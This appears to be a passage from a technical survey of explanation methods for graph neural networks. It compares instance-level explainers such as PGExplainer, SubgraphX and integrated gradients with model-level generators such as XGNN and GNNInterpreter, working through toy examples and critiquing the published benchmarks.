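After training, PGExplainer explains a new graph in one pass over its edges. The original paper reported speed-ups of up to 108 times over GNNExplainer, not counting PGExplainer's training. In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) timed both methods on 50 molecules. GNNExplainer took 16.2 seconds per molecule, and PGExplainer took 0.02 seconds after 362 seconds of training. At those speeds, PGExplainer takes less total time, including training, when there are at least 23 molecules to explain.

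PGExplainer's accuracy is harder to judge. In its 2020 paper, its AUC on planted motifs was up to 13.0% higher than the best baseline's in node classification and up to 24.7% higher in graph classification. The paper gave standard deviations only for PGExplainer, and a reviewer for the conference that accepted it asked why (NeurIPS, 2020). The reviewer also found the description too unclear to replicate and criticised the lack of source code, which the final version provides.

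Later comparisons mostly use two scores. Fidelity+ is the fall in the predicted class's score when the explanation is removed from the graph, so high values are good. Fidelity− is the fall when only the explanation is kept, so low values are good. PGExplainer's results on these scores vary widely:

- On the 50 molecules, Yuan and colleagues measured a Fidelity+ of 0.18 for PGExplainer and 0.19 for GNNExplainer.
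- Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliceGX*, found PGExplainer well ahead of GNNExplainer on the citation network Cora (0.27 against 0.11) but well behind on Tree-Cycles (0.37 against 0.61).
- Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, subtracted Fidelity− from Fidelity+. PGExplainer scored below zero in 3 of 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, which means that the rest of the graph supported the label better than the explanation did.

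Unstable training may account for part of this spread. The gradient of an edge's weight with respect to ω is ê(1 − ê)/τ. At τ = 1, this is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when the weight is 0.99. If the small network pushes all edge weights towards 1 early in training, or the size penalty pushes them all towards 0, the gradient almost vanishes and training may not recover. All graphs share the small network's weights, so one failed run makes every explanation unreliable. It is worth training PGExplainer with several seeds and checking that the scores differ between a graph's edges.

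Explanation size also affects the scores. In *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026), PGExplainer's fidelity on MUTAG rose from 0.234 to 0.331 when the size limit was raised from 6 to 12, so fidelity scores are comparable only at equal sizes.

PGExplainer suits large collections of similar graphs. It does not score node features, and its small network has to extrapolate on graphs unlike those it was trained on. It scores each edge from embeddings alone, so if a molecule has two identical NO₂ groups in equivalent positions and either one is enough for the label, their edges get identical scores. In that case, GNNExplainer may keep only one of the groups.

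### Connected subgraphs: SubgraphX

Yuan and colleagues objected that mask-based methods score edges one by one, and that the highest-scoring edges may not be connected. Their method, SubgraphX, scores whole connected subgraphs and returns the best one below a size limit.

Its score is a Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that divides a team's winnings fairly among the players. The candidate subgraph Gᵢ counts as one player and every other node as a player of its own, and P is the set of all players. If f(S) is the predicted probability of the class when only the players in S are present, the score is

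φ(Gᵢ) = Σ [|S|! (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|!] · (f(S ∪ {Gᵢ}) − f(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S of players other than Gᵢ. Each term measures how much Gᵢ adds to a set of other nodes. To make a node absent, SubgraphX sets its features to zero but leaves its edges in place, because GNNs are sensitive to changes in structure.

In the toy network with one message-passing layer, the path a–b–c has features 1, 2 and 3, a sum readout of 14 and the label "high" because 14 is at least 10. Node a contributes 2 to the readout, and b and c contribute 6 each. Let f be 1 if the label is "high" and 0 otherwise. For the subgraph {a, b}, the only other player is c. The subgraph gives a readout of 8 alone, which adds 0 to f, but adding it to c raises the readout from 6 to 14, which adds 1. Its Shapley value is the average, ½. The subgraph {b, c} gives a readout of 12 alone and has a Shapley value of 1,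 so SubgraphX with a limit of two nodes returns {b, c}. Scoring each candidate by running the network on it alone would give {a, b} a 0 and ignore what it contributes together with c.

SubgraphX finds candidates by Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the whole graph, and each step down deletes one node with its edges. If the graph falls apart, only the largest piece remains. When the subgraph is small enough, the search credits its score to every deletion on the path and starts again from the root. At each branch it takes the deletion with the highest value of

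Q + λR√N/(1 + C).

Q is the average final score that this deletion has led to, and R is the score of the subgraph right after the deletion. C is the number of times the search has chosen this deletion, N is the total number of choices made at this branch, and λ controls how much the search explores. The search favours rarely tried deletions in early rounds and deletions that led to high scores in later rounds.

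Each step adds to the running time. For a five-node candidate in a 25-node graph, the exact formula has 2²⁰ (about a million) terms, so SubgraphX averages over 100 sampled sets, drawn only from nodes within L steps of the candidate in an L-layer network. The sampling must follow the weights in the formula, because drawing every set with equal probability would estimate the Banzhaf value instead. With the original settings of 20 rounds and 12 deletions per branch, shrinking 25 nodes to 15 can take up to 20 × 10 × 12 × 100 × 2 = 480,000 runs of the network. Larger graphs need more deletions, and each run takes longer.

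In the timing experiment on 50 molecules, SubgraphX took 77.8 seconds per molecule. Its Fidelity+ was 0.55, about three times that of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer (the paper incorrectly says 300% higher). Sampling from all nodes instead of the L-step neighbourhood took 865.4 seconds for a similar Fidelity+ of 0.53, but that version drew 1,000 samples per candidate, ten times as many as SubgraphX, which accounts for most of the difference in speed. Trying deletions of well-connected nodes first took 21.5 seconds, against 107.2 seconds for starting with poorly connected ones, but lowered Fidelity+ from 0.66 to 0.61.

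Mahlau, Berg and Kayser (2023), in *[Re] On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, reimplemented the method and confirmed that it outperforms GNNExplainer on MUTAG, though it takes about seven times as long to run. They also improved it by starting from a greedy solution and replacing the Shapley value with fidelity. The gain in fidelity is not very surprising, since the search then optimises the measure used to evaluate it.

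SubgraphX is a good choice for explaining a few predictions on small graphs, particularly when the network is a black box. It is impractical on large graphs. In tests by Yu and colleagues, it did not finish within 24 hours on two large graphs, one of reviews and one from Amazon.

### Edges that matter only together

Chen and colleagues tackle interactions between edges without a tree search. Their example is the nitro group, which loses its meaning if an explainer tests its two N–O bonds separately. Their method, SeeExplainer, first divides the graph into groups and then removes whole groups:

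1. Choose the √n nodes with the most neighbours as centres, where n is the number of nodes, and assign every other node to a centre by breadth-first search.
2. Try to split each group around its two best-connected nodes. Keep the split if the two parts' ratios of edges to nodes add up to more than the ratio of the whole group, and repeat.
3. Delete each group in turn, and then each edge between groups, and record how far the class's score falls.
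4. Keep the groups and edges whose removal costs more than the removal of an average single edge.

Finding the groups takes time proportional to (m + n) log n for m edges, and the method needs no training. On Mutagenicity with a graph convolutional network, SeeExplainer had a combined fidelity (Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−) of 87.7%, compared with 57.7% for the best competitor. It had the highest score on all ten datasets with both architectures.

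These comparisons may favour SeeExplainer, because users can't set the size of its explanations. Chen and colleagues averaged fidelity over five levels of sparsity, the share of the graph that an explanation leaves out. SeeExplainer's score varied by only about one part in a billion across the levels, so it returned practically the same explanation each time, while the competitors' explanations had to shrink as sparsity increased.

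The grouping step also doesn't use the GNN. It keeps a nitro group's three atoms together because their ratio is 2/3, while the ratios of the best split add up to only 1/2. But it cuts a ring of six atoms in two, because the whole ring has a ratio of 1 and the ratios of its halves add up to 4/3. If the network relies on whole rings, the method has to reassemble them from the parts that pass the threshold.

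### Gradients

Saliency and Input×Gradient take the least computation, one forward and one backward pass. Saliency takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each input feature and uses its absolute value or square as the feature's importance. For the toy network's readout, the gradients for a, b and c are 2, 3 and 2, so Saliency ranks a and c equally, although c contributes 6 to the readout and a only 2. Input×Gradient multiplies each gradient by the feature's value and gives 2, 6 and 6, the exact contributions.

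Yuan and colleagues warn in their 2020 survey that both methods fail when the output has saturated. If the network caps the readout at 10 and the uncapped value is 14, small changes to the input don't change the output, so all gradients are zero and no node seems to matter.

Integrated gradients solves this by following the features from a baseline x′, often all zeros, to their actual values x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

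In the capped network, the gradients are 2, 3 and 2 until the readout reaches 10 at t = 5/7, and zero after that. The attributions are 1.43, 4.29 and 4.29. They sum to 10, which is the difference between the output and the baseline's output. This property is called completeness. The choice of baseline is still a weakness because, as with masking, a zero baseline gives no credit to a feature whose value of 0 is informative.

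Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps. With five equal steps, each evaluated at its end, the attributions in the example sum to 8.4, and with 50 steps they sum to 9.8. More steps reduce the error, but each one needs another forward and backward pass.

*A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents APEX, a framework that removes this error by building the GNN only from polynomial operations. The Aumann–Shapley value extends the Shapley value to continuous quantities, and integrated gradients computes it along a straight line. The activation function in APEX, for example, is z + θz², where θ is learned in training. Each of the L blocks at most doubles the polynomial's degree, so the gradient along the path has a degree of at most 2ᴸ − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a rule that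 evaluates a function at m specially chosen points, integrates polynomials up to degree 2m − 1 exactly, so 2ᴸ⁻¹ points are enough. With four blocks, eight points are enough, and the completeness error did fall to the level of rounding at eight points.

Compared with a standard GNN of the same size, the polynomial network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on four datasets and gained slightly on a fifth. Feng and colleagues also report better Fidelity+ and Fidelity− than GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and integrated gradients with 50 steps. They credit the network and attribution method together, so the experiment does not show how much exact integration contributes. APEX cannot explain existing networks that contain ReLU, softmax attention or batch normalisation, so a team has to choose APEX before training.

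For other networks, gradients are a sensible method to try first. He and colleagues showed that GNNExplainer's mask often contains little more information than the sign of the edge gradients, so a method that needs more computation should have to beat this baseline.

### Following the signal forward: DEGREE

Most of the methods above feed the GNN altered graphs, which may look nothing like its training data. *DEGREE* leaves the graph whole and splits the computation. The user picks a group of nodes, the target, and all other nodes form the background. DEGREE divides each layer's input X into a target part Xᵞ and a background part Xᵝ, and computes how much of the output comes from each. For a graph convolution with weights W and bias b, it computes

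γ = ĀXᵞW, β = ĀXᵝW,

Xᵞ_next = γ + b·|γ|/(|γ| + |β|), Xᵝ_next = β + b·|β|/(|γ| + |β|),

where Ā is the adjacency matrix with a loop at every node, scaled by the nodes' degrees. The matrix products split exactly because they are linear. The bias belongs to neither part, so the two share it in proportion to their size. At a ReLU, the target part becomes ReLU(Xᵞ), and the background part becomes whatever remains of the layer's output.

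Suppose the target is node c of the path a–b–c, and the layer sums without scaling, adds a bias of −4 and applies a ReLU.

| Node | Sum (target, background) | With bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 3 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| b | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| c | 3, 2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |

The sum readout is 3, of which DEGREE attributes 1.6 to c and 1.4 to the other two nodes.

The ReLU rule treats the target and the background differently. If a neuron receives 3 from the target and −5 from the background, it outputs 0, but the rule gives the target +3 and the background −3. If the target contributes −5 and the background 3, both get 0. A group's score thus depends partly on which group the user calls the target.

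DEGREE searches for a good subgraph by merging single nodes step by step into larger groups. It scores each group by how much the group adds to randomly chosen surroundings, much as SubgraphX does, but without zeroing any features. It requires no training, but it needs all the network's weights and a splitting rule for every type of layer, so an unusual layer means extra work.

### Walks: GNN-LRP

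GNN-LRP gives scores to walks, the routes along which information travels from layer to layer. A second layer in the toy network gives node a the value 9, which is the sum of five walks:

| Walk | Contribution |
|---|---|
| a → a → a | 1 |
| a → b → a | 1 |
| b → a → a | 2 |
| b → b → a | 2 |
| c → b → a | 3 |

A score for node b alone would combine its own feature with c's feature, which merely passes through b. Walks keep the two apart.

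Real networks are not linear, so the contributions are not simple products. According to Kakkad and colleagues, GNN-LRP treats the network as a polynomial near the given input. It estimates the polynomial's terms with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs to each layer.

The difficulty with GNN-LRP is the number of walks. If every node has d neighbours, about (d + 1)ᴸ walks lead to a given node through L layers. Three layers give 27 walks for an atom with two neighbours, but 132,651 for a user with 50 contacts. GNN-LRP therefore suits shallow networks on sparse graphs, when you want to know how information reached a node.

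### Only inputs and outputs: GraphLIME and PGM-Explainer

Surrogate methods fit a simple model to the GNN's behaviour around one prediction and read the explanation from that model. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) describes two of them, including GraphLIME, which explains a node's label through its features. GraphLIME fits a non-linear regression to the features and GNN predictions of nodes within a few steps, keeping only a few features. It does not explain the role of edges, and on BA-Shapes the nodes have no informative features for it to use.

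PGM-Explainer replaces the features of randomly chosen nodes with their average values and records how the prediction changes. After many repetitions, it selects the most influential nodes and fits a Bayesian network to these samples. The network is a diagram of how the probability of one event depends on others, and it can show that one node matters only if another is present. However, with too few samples, the diagram can show dependencies that the GNN does not have.

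Duval and Malliaros's own method, GraphSVX, fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients approximate Shapley values for nodes and features together. It removes a node by cutting its edges. This would disconnect a node three steps from the one being explained whenever the nodes between them are removed, so GraphSVX keeps one shortest path open.

### What would change the label: CF-GNNExplainer

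CF-GNNExplainer searches for counterfactual explanations. *DEGREE* summarises this as finding the smallest number of edges whose deletion changes the prediction. Like GNNExplainer, CF-GNNExplainer learns a mask by gradient descent, but its loss favours a lower score for the predicted class until the label flips, and penalises every deleted edge. In the two-edge network, deleting edge 1 lowers the logit from 2.5 to −1.5 and changes the answer to "no", while deleting edge 2 lowers it only to 2, so the explanation is edge 1.

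The result is easy to check by deleting the edges and running the network again. But the explanation may miss part of the reason for the label. If a molecule has two NO₂ groups and either one is enough for the label, CF-GNNExplainer has to break both. If a label depends on one fragile edge and many robust ones, CF-GNNExplainer returns only the fragile one. The altered graph may also be impossible, such as a molecule with a broken ring that no chemist could make.

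### One layer at a time: SliceGX

The previous methods explain the final output, but someone debugging a network may want to know at which layer a prediction went wrong. SliceGX, by Yu and colleagues, addresses this by connecting the first l layers of the trained GNN directly to its final classifier. This requires all layers to produce vectors of the same length. The shortened network outputs the label the GNN would have given after layer l.

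SliceGX then looks for a connected subgraph that preserves the label in both the shortened and the full network, or whose removal changes the label in both. It adds nodes in pairs, preferring nodes that influence many others and whose embeddings differ from their neighbours', and tests whether the result meets the condition. If not, it swaps nodes, and if that fails too, it returns the whole l-step neighbourhood. Yu and colleagues prove that the greedy selection reaches at least half of the best possible score for influence and diversity, but this guarantee does not cover fidelity.

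In one case study, a three-layer network classified a fraudulent review as benign. Versions of the network shortened to one or two layers classified it correctly, and the explanation for layer 3 pointed to a benign review three steps away. These results suggested retraining or removing the third layer.

For the final layer, SliceGX had the best Fidelity+ and Fidelity− of seven explainers on all six datasets. On Cora, its Fidelity+ was 0.71, against 0.64 for the next best, and it ran 6 to 55 times faster than its competitors. But the size limit was generous, at 5% of all nodes in the graph. On Tree-Cycles this is 43 nodes, while a tree node with three neighbours can reach at most 22 nodes in three steps. An explanation can therefore include everything the prediction depends on, so SliceGX's perfect Fidelity− of 0 on that dataset is less impressive.

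### The methods compared

The costs in the table are for explaining one prediction. "Pass" means one run of the GNN, forward or forward and backward.

| Method | Unit explained | Access needed | Cost per instance | Tasks | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | Edges | Embeddings; gradients during training | One pass, after training on many graphs | Node, graph | A failed training run spoils all explanations |
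| SubgraphX | Connected subgraph | Inputs and outputs | Up to hundreds of thousands of passes | Node, graph | Too slow on large graphs |
| SeeExplainer | Groups of nodes and edges between them | Inputs and outputs | One pass per edge, plus one per group | Graph | Cuts through a pattern that the network uses |
| Saliency, Input×Gradient | Features, nodes or edges | Gradients | One pass | Node, graph | Zero scores where the output is saturated |
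| Integrated gradients | Features, nodes | Gradients | One pass per step, often 50 | Node, graph | Result depends on the baseline |
| APEX | Features, nodes | A polynomial network | Eight passes with four blocks | Node, graph | Cannot explain an existing ReLU network |
| DEGREE | Groups of nodes | All weights | One split pass per group tested | Node, graph | Score depends on which group is the target |
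| GNN-LRP | Walks | All weights | Grows exponentially with the number of layers | Node, graph | Too many walks to compute or read |
| GraphLIME | Node features | Inputs and outputs | One pass and a small regression | Node | Ignores edges; needs informative features |
| PGM-Explainer | Nodes and their dependencies | Inputs and outputs | One pass per random sample | Node, graph | Finds false dependencies from too few samples |
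| CF-GNNExplainer | Edges to delete | Gradients | One pass per training round | Node | Finds an impossible graph or only part of the reason |
| SliceGX | Connected subgraph for each layer | Layer outputs and gradients | A greedy search, with passes to test the result | Node | Returns the whole neighbourhood if the search fails |

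## Showing what the network looks for in a whole class: XGNN and its successors

GNNExplainer's class prototypes give only a limited picture of what a network associates with a whole class, such as mutagenic molecules. Model-level methods study this directly, usually by generating a new graph that the network assigns to the class with high probability.

### Why the method for images fails on graphs

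Input optimisation is the usual way to show what an image classifier looks for in a class. The user starts from a random image, freezes the network's weights and changes the pixels by gradient ascent to raise the class score. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, give three reasons why this method does not carry over to graphs.

Gradient ascent can change a pixel gradually, but an edge is either present or absent. It might move an entry of the adjacency matrix to 0.37, which does not correspond to any bond in a molecule. An optimised image can be abstract and still show recognisable shapes, whereas a graph with faint edges between all its nodes has no recognisable structure. Many graphs also have to obey rules, such as the limit of four bonds for a carbon atom. These rules have no gradient, so they cannot simply be added to the objective.

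### XGNN: building a graph edge by edge

XGNN avoids fractional edges by adding one whole edge at a time. It learns which edges to add through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with high rewards.

The user chooses a target class, a starting graph (usually a single node), limits on the number of nodes and steps, and a candidate set with one node of each available type. For molecules in MUTAG, the candidate set has seven atoms, including carbon and bromine. If nodes have no types, the set has one node.

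1. XGNN places the candidates beside the current graph, without edges, and a small GNN, the generator, computes a vector for every node.
2. The generator turns these vectors into probabilities and samples the new edge's start node, which must already be in the graph.
3. It combines every node's vector with that of the start node and samples the end node. If the end node is a candidate, the graph gains a node. If it is already in the graph, the new edge closes a cycle.
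4. XGNN computes a reward for the new graph and updates the generator.
5. If the reward is negative, XGNN undoes the edge.

The reward for a new graph G is

R = [p(G) − 1/ℓ] + λ₁ · average of [p(G′) − 1/ℓ] + λ₂ · R_rules,

where p is the explained network's probability for the target class and ℓ is the number of classes. The first term is positive if the network favours the target class more than an even split would. The second comes from rollouts: the generator completes the graph several times (ten in the experiments), and XGNN averages the scores of the completed graphs G′. The third is a penalty for breaking a rule, such as exceeding an atom's valence (the number of bonds it can form).

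Suppose there are two classes and λ₁ is 1. Adding an edge produces a graph with a predicted probability of 0.4 for the target class, but the graphs completed from it in rollouts average 0.9. Subtracting 0.5, the probability of a random guess, from each gives a reward of −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3, so XGNN keeps the edge. Without rollouts, the reward would be −0.1 and XGNN would remove the edge. Rollouts matter for cycles because a cycle is only a path until its last edge is added.

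The generator's update is a policy gradient, which minimises

loss = −R · [log p(start) + log p(end)],

where the two probabilities are those that the generator gave to the nodes it sampled. A positive reward makes the same choices more likely next time, and a negative one makes them less likely. (The paper writes the loss as −R times two cross-entropies, which under the usual definition of cross-entropy would have the opposite effect.)

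### What XGNN generated

Yuan and colleagues first tested XGNN on Is_Acyclic, a synthetic dataset whose two classes are graphs with cycles (such as grids and wheels) and graphs without them (such as stars and trees). The network they explained had a training accuracy of 97.8%. XGNN's graphs for the cyclic class always contained cycles, and those for the acyclic class never did. With a limit of three nodes, the network's predicted probability for the cyclic graph was only 0.7544. No three-node graph scores higher, but the generator can build only two, a path and a triangle.

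The second test used the original MUTAG dataset and a network with a training accuracy of 96.3%. When XGNN started from a carbon atom, the graphs it generated for the mutagenic class often contained carbon rings and NO₂ groups, which agrees with the chemistry. Chlorine was common in the non-mutagenic graphs, and the network always classified graphs that combined chlorine, bromine and fluorine as non-mutagenic.

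When Yuan and colleagues varied the starting atom, however, XGNN also produced graphs with chlorine that the network classified as mutagenic. They interpret this as a limitation of the network, but the label may not have depended on the chlorine. A high-scoring graph shows a combination that is enough for the network to predict the class, but not how much each atom contributes.

Both networks average the node embeddings in their readout, which favours small graphs made up mostly of the decisive pattern. The three atoms of an NO₂ group account for three fifths of the average in a five-atom graph but only a sixth in an 18-atom molecule, the typical size in MUTAG. A generated graph can therefore score higher than real molecules that contain the same group.

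### High scores for unrealistic graphs

The valence rule does not guarantee that XGNN's graphs are real compounds. Other kinds of data would need new rules, and for some data nobody knows how to state them.

Without good rules, maximising the class score can produce graphs very unlike the training data. In the toy network with one message-passing layer and a sum readout, every added edge raises the readout. If all features are 3, a path of four nodes scores 30 and a graph with all six possible edges scores 48. Maximising the score therefore selects the complete graph, even if the network was trained only on paths.

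Yue, Qu and Gan (2025), in *GIN-Graph*, found the same problem in a network trained on MUTAG. The network gave two useless graphs a probability of nearly 100% for the non-mutagenic class. One had nearly every possible edge, and the other was almost a single chain.

### Staying close to the class average: GNNInterpreter

Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, returned to gradient ascent but applied it to probabilities instead of edges. Each pair of nodes has a probability of sharing an edge, and each node has a probability for every node type. GNNInterpreter adjusts these probabilities to maximise the average, over sampled graphs G, of

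φ_c(G) + μ · cos(ψ(G), ψ̄_c).

Here φ_c is the network's score for class c before the softmax, ψ(G) is the graph's embedding, and ψ̄_c is the average embedding of the training graphs in class c. The cosine is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, and μ sets its weight. This second term replaces the hand-written rules, on the assumption that a graph with an embedding like those of real members of the class will also look like them.

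The sampling uses the same smooth coin toss as PGExplainer, so the probabilities have a gradient. Further penalties limit the number of edges and favour connected graphs. After training, the user draws ordinary graphs from the learned probabilities. The method took 12 seconds per class on MUTAG, compared with 128 for XGNN.

The table shows the average class probability of 1,000 graphs from each source.

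| Dataset and class | XGNN | GNNInterpreter | Random graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, mutagenic | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.068 |
| MUTAG, non-mutagenic | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.932 |
| Is_Acyclic, cyclic | 0.076 | 0.999 | 0.143 |
| Is_Acyclic, acyclic | 0.927 | 1.000 | 0.857 |

The random-graph column is the most informative, because a score of 1.000 for the non-mutagenic class means little if the network already gives random graphs a 93% chance of belonging to it. A class can also lack a distinctive pattern. GNNInterpreter's non-mutagenic graph showed none, and Wang and Shen conclude that the network probably uses the class as a default when it finds no evidence of mutagenicity.

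XGNN failed on Is_Acyclic in this comparison, where its graphs never grew beyond two nodes even after extensive tuning. Wang and Shen could not load the original network and used one of their own instead, so this is not an exact replication. For the cyclic class, XGNN may have undone edges too readily, since every cycle starts as an acyclic path, but that would not explain why its acyclic graphs also stopped at two nodes.

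When Wang and Shen removed the embedding term, the score for the mutagenic class rose, but the NO₂ groups disappeared from the generated graphs.

### When the class average is not enough: GIN-Graph

The two useless graphs that Yue and colleagues found also had cosine similarities above 0.9, so the embedding term would not have ruled them out. To catch such cases, they count a graph's edges per node, x, and compare this with the mean μ and standard deviation σ for the class. (This μ is unrelated to GNNInterpreter's weight.) They combine the three criteria in a validation score,

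v = ∛(s · p · d), d = exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²),

where s is the embedding similarity and p the class probability. For non-mutagenic molecules, μ is 1.12 and σ is 0.044. A chain of ten atoms has 0.9 edges per node, five standard deviations below the mean. Even with p = 1 and s = 0.9, its score is only about 0.015.

GIN-Graph trains two networks against each other. One generates graphs, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator's loss is lower when its graphs fool the second network and when the network being explained gives them a high probability of belonging to the target class. The generator learns from the data to make realistic graphs, without hand-written rules.

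Yue and colleagues also found that making an explanation realistic can conflict with showing the pattern that determines the class. In Motif, a synthetic dataset from the GNNInterpreter paper, each graph has more than 50 nodes, and a motif of four or five nodes determines its class. The network classified at least 99% of graphs correctly with their motifs and almost none without them, but the embeddings of the motifs alone were far from those of the full graphs. An explainer that stays close to the class average therefore tends to produce a typical whole graph, even when the motif determines the class. GIN-Graph prunes the training graphs first to address this, but on MUTAG the pruning sometimes broke the carbon rings.

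GIN-Graph's ten best graphs for the house motif had an average validation score of 0.970, compared with 0.119 for GNNInterpreter. On two of the three classes of another dataset, Cyclicity, both methods scored close to zero. The comparison somewhat favours GIN-Graph, because the validation score is higher for graphs that resemble the data, and GIN-Graph is trained to produce such graphs. Yue and colleagues also used their knowledge of the datasets to choose the example graphs they show for both methods, and a user with an unfamiliar network would lack that knowledge.

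### Many graphs instead of one: XInsight

XGNN trains its generator to maximize reward, so it tends to find one kind of graph per class. Laird, Madushanka and colleagues (2023) object in *XInsight* that this hides other patterns the network may also accept. XInsight also builds graphs edge by edge, but uses a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each graph with a probability proportional to its reward. The reward is the probability that the network being explained assigns to the class, or zero if that network predicts another class. If two graphs have rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, the GFlowNet should generate them in a ratio of 3 to 2.

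For a network trained on MUTAG, Laird and colleagues generated 16 compounds and projected their embeddings onto a plane, where they saw five clusters. The clusters differed in lipophilicity, a measure of how well a compound dissolves in fat. Chemists associate lipophilicity with mutagenicity. In a sample of 32 real compounds from MUTAG, the average lipophilicity was 4.14 for the mutagenic ones and 2.18 for the others.

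This suggests a hypothesis about the network, but the evidence is weak. The five clusters contain only 16 compounds, about three each, and one mutagenic cluster had low lipophilicity. The difference between the real compounds shows that the property separates the classes in the data, not that the network relies on it. XInsight's reward also does nothing to keep graphs realistic. With two classes, a graph that the network assigns to the class with probability 1 is only about twice as likely to be generated as one with probability just above 0.5, so the output can include many odd graphs that the network barely assigns to the class.

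### Choosing among realistic graphs: DiGNNExplainer

Das and Heindorf (2025), in *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, separate the two goals. Their method, DiGNNExplainer, first trains a diffusion model on real graphs or on small samples from one large graph. The model learns to generate graphs by removing noise step by step. DiGNNExplainer then generates 1,536 candidates and uses the explained network only to select the one with the highest probability for each class. Unlike XGNN, it also generates node features, such as the keywords of a research paper, using a second set of diffusion models.

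Das and Heindorf also extended the older methods to node classification and compared the average class probability of the chosen graphs. Since a network's class probabilities add up to one, a method scores one divided by the number of classes if its graphs all get the same prediction. The second column lists this baseline. D4Explainer is another diffusion method, and DBLP is a citation network with four research areas as classes.

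| Dataset | Baseline | XGNN | GNNInterpreter | D4Explainer | DiGNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.50 | 0.952 | 0.780 | 0.433 | 1.000 |
| DBLP | 0.25 | 0.243 | 0.561 | 0.306 | 0.641 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.263 | 0.343 | 0.315 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.50 | 0.521 | 0.520 | 0.510 | 0.507 |

On the two synthetic node classification datasets, no method did much better than the baseline. Das and Heindorf attribute this to the network, which strongly favoured the class of nodes outside the motifs. They also report a score of 0.999 on DBLP, but for a different network that uses the real node features, so the gain over the other explainers is not due to the explainer alone.

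DiGNNExplainer's graphs had the most realistic numbers of neighbours per node on six of seven datasets. But XGNN's graphs had more realistic eigenvalue spectra, which summarise a graph's overall structure, on all seven. DiGNNExplainer is also much slower, taking 5,875 seconds on DBLP, compared with 79 for GNNInterpreter.

### Rules in words: GnnXemplar

For node classification in large graphs, a small example graph may be the wrong kind of explanation, because a node's neighbourhood can contain thousands of nodes and hardly ever recurs exactly. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GnnXemplar*, describe each class with written rules instead:

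1. Find each training node's nearest neighbours in the embedding space among nodes with the same predicted class.
2. Select a few exemplars, nodes that together are near neighbours of as many other nodes as possible.
3. Give a large language model summaries of nodes that an exemplar represents and of nodes that it does not, and ask for a short program that separates them.
4. Run the program, return its mistakes to the language model, and repeat until the program is accurate enough.
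5. Let the language model translate the program into plain language. A node belongs to the class if it meets the rule of at least one exemplar.

On eight datasets, the rules agreed with the network's prediction for 78% to 93% of test nodes. GNNInterpreter's patterns could be applied to only three of the datasets, where they agreed about half the time. In a user study, 60 participants each compared five pairs of explanations and preferred text to drawings of subgraphs in 200 of the 300 comparisons. The study did not measure whether text helped people understand the network better.

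The rules helped Armgaan and colleagues find an error in a network that predicted whether users of a question-and-answer site would stay active. In the data, inactive users mostly connect to active ones, but the rule linked them to other inactive users. When the researchers inspected the predictions, they found that the network had wrongly labelled the inactive users' neighbours as inactive too.

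However, the summaries include the network's own predictions for neighbouring nodes. A rule such as "most neighbours are predicted to be in the same class" can match the network's output well without showing which features the network used. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reveal the network's internal mechanism.

### Patterns built into the network: GraphOracle

Other researchers build the class patterns into the network, sometimes through its pooling layers. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents GraphOracle, a method in which the network extracts subgraphs by random walks, measures how similar each input's embedding is to the subgraphs' embeddings, and classifies the input from these similarities. The subgraphs with the largest weights for a class explain that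 class.

On MUTAG, keeping or removing the top half of GraphOracle's subgraphs gave a combined fidelity of 32.7 percentage points, against 0.5 for the better of two competitors. For most datasets, however, the classifier has two layers, and the first mixes the subgraphs' similarities, so a weight in the second does not correspond to a single subgraph. GraphOracle also cannot explain an existing network, and on Mutagenicity it was less accurate than a standard GNN (76% against 82%).

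Liu and colleagues also ran XGNN on BA-2Motifs. The graphs it generated contained neither the house nor the five-node cycle, but this is a failure of XGNN only if the network relied on those motifs.

### Reading a generated pattern

Generated graphs are best used to suggest hypotheses that can be tested on ordinary graphs. Wang and Shen did this for a network that was 99.6% accurate on Motif. For the class whose motif is a house with crossed diagonals, GNNInterpreter generated a graph that did not match the true motif. From this graph, they guessed that the network's prediction depends only on how many neighbours of each colour each node has. They then built eight wrong motifs that fit this rule and attached each one to the same 5,000 base graphs. The network assigned between 55% and 88% of these graphs to the crossed-house class, a weakness that was not visible in the test accuracy.

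The same test can show that a guess is incomplete. For the class whose motif is four fully connected nodes, they tried seven wrong motifs that fit their rule. Six raised the average probability of the class to about 0.59, but the seventh left it near zero, so the network must also depend on something the rule leaves out.

Before testing a pattern, it helps to generate several with different starting nodes and size limits and compare their scores with those of random graphs. Features that recur across the generated patterns are a better guide to what the network looks for than any single graph.

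Even a confirmed pattern does not explain the label of a particular input. The input may not contain the pattern, or the network may have labeled it for another reason. GNNInterpreter's graph for the mutagenic class had five NO₂ groups, because repeating a group made the network more confident. A chemist whose molecule has one NO₂ group cannot tell from this graph whether one is enough for the network to call the molecule mutagenic. To find out, the chemist has to remove the group from that molecule and run the network again.

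## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

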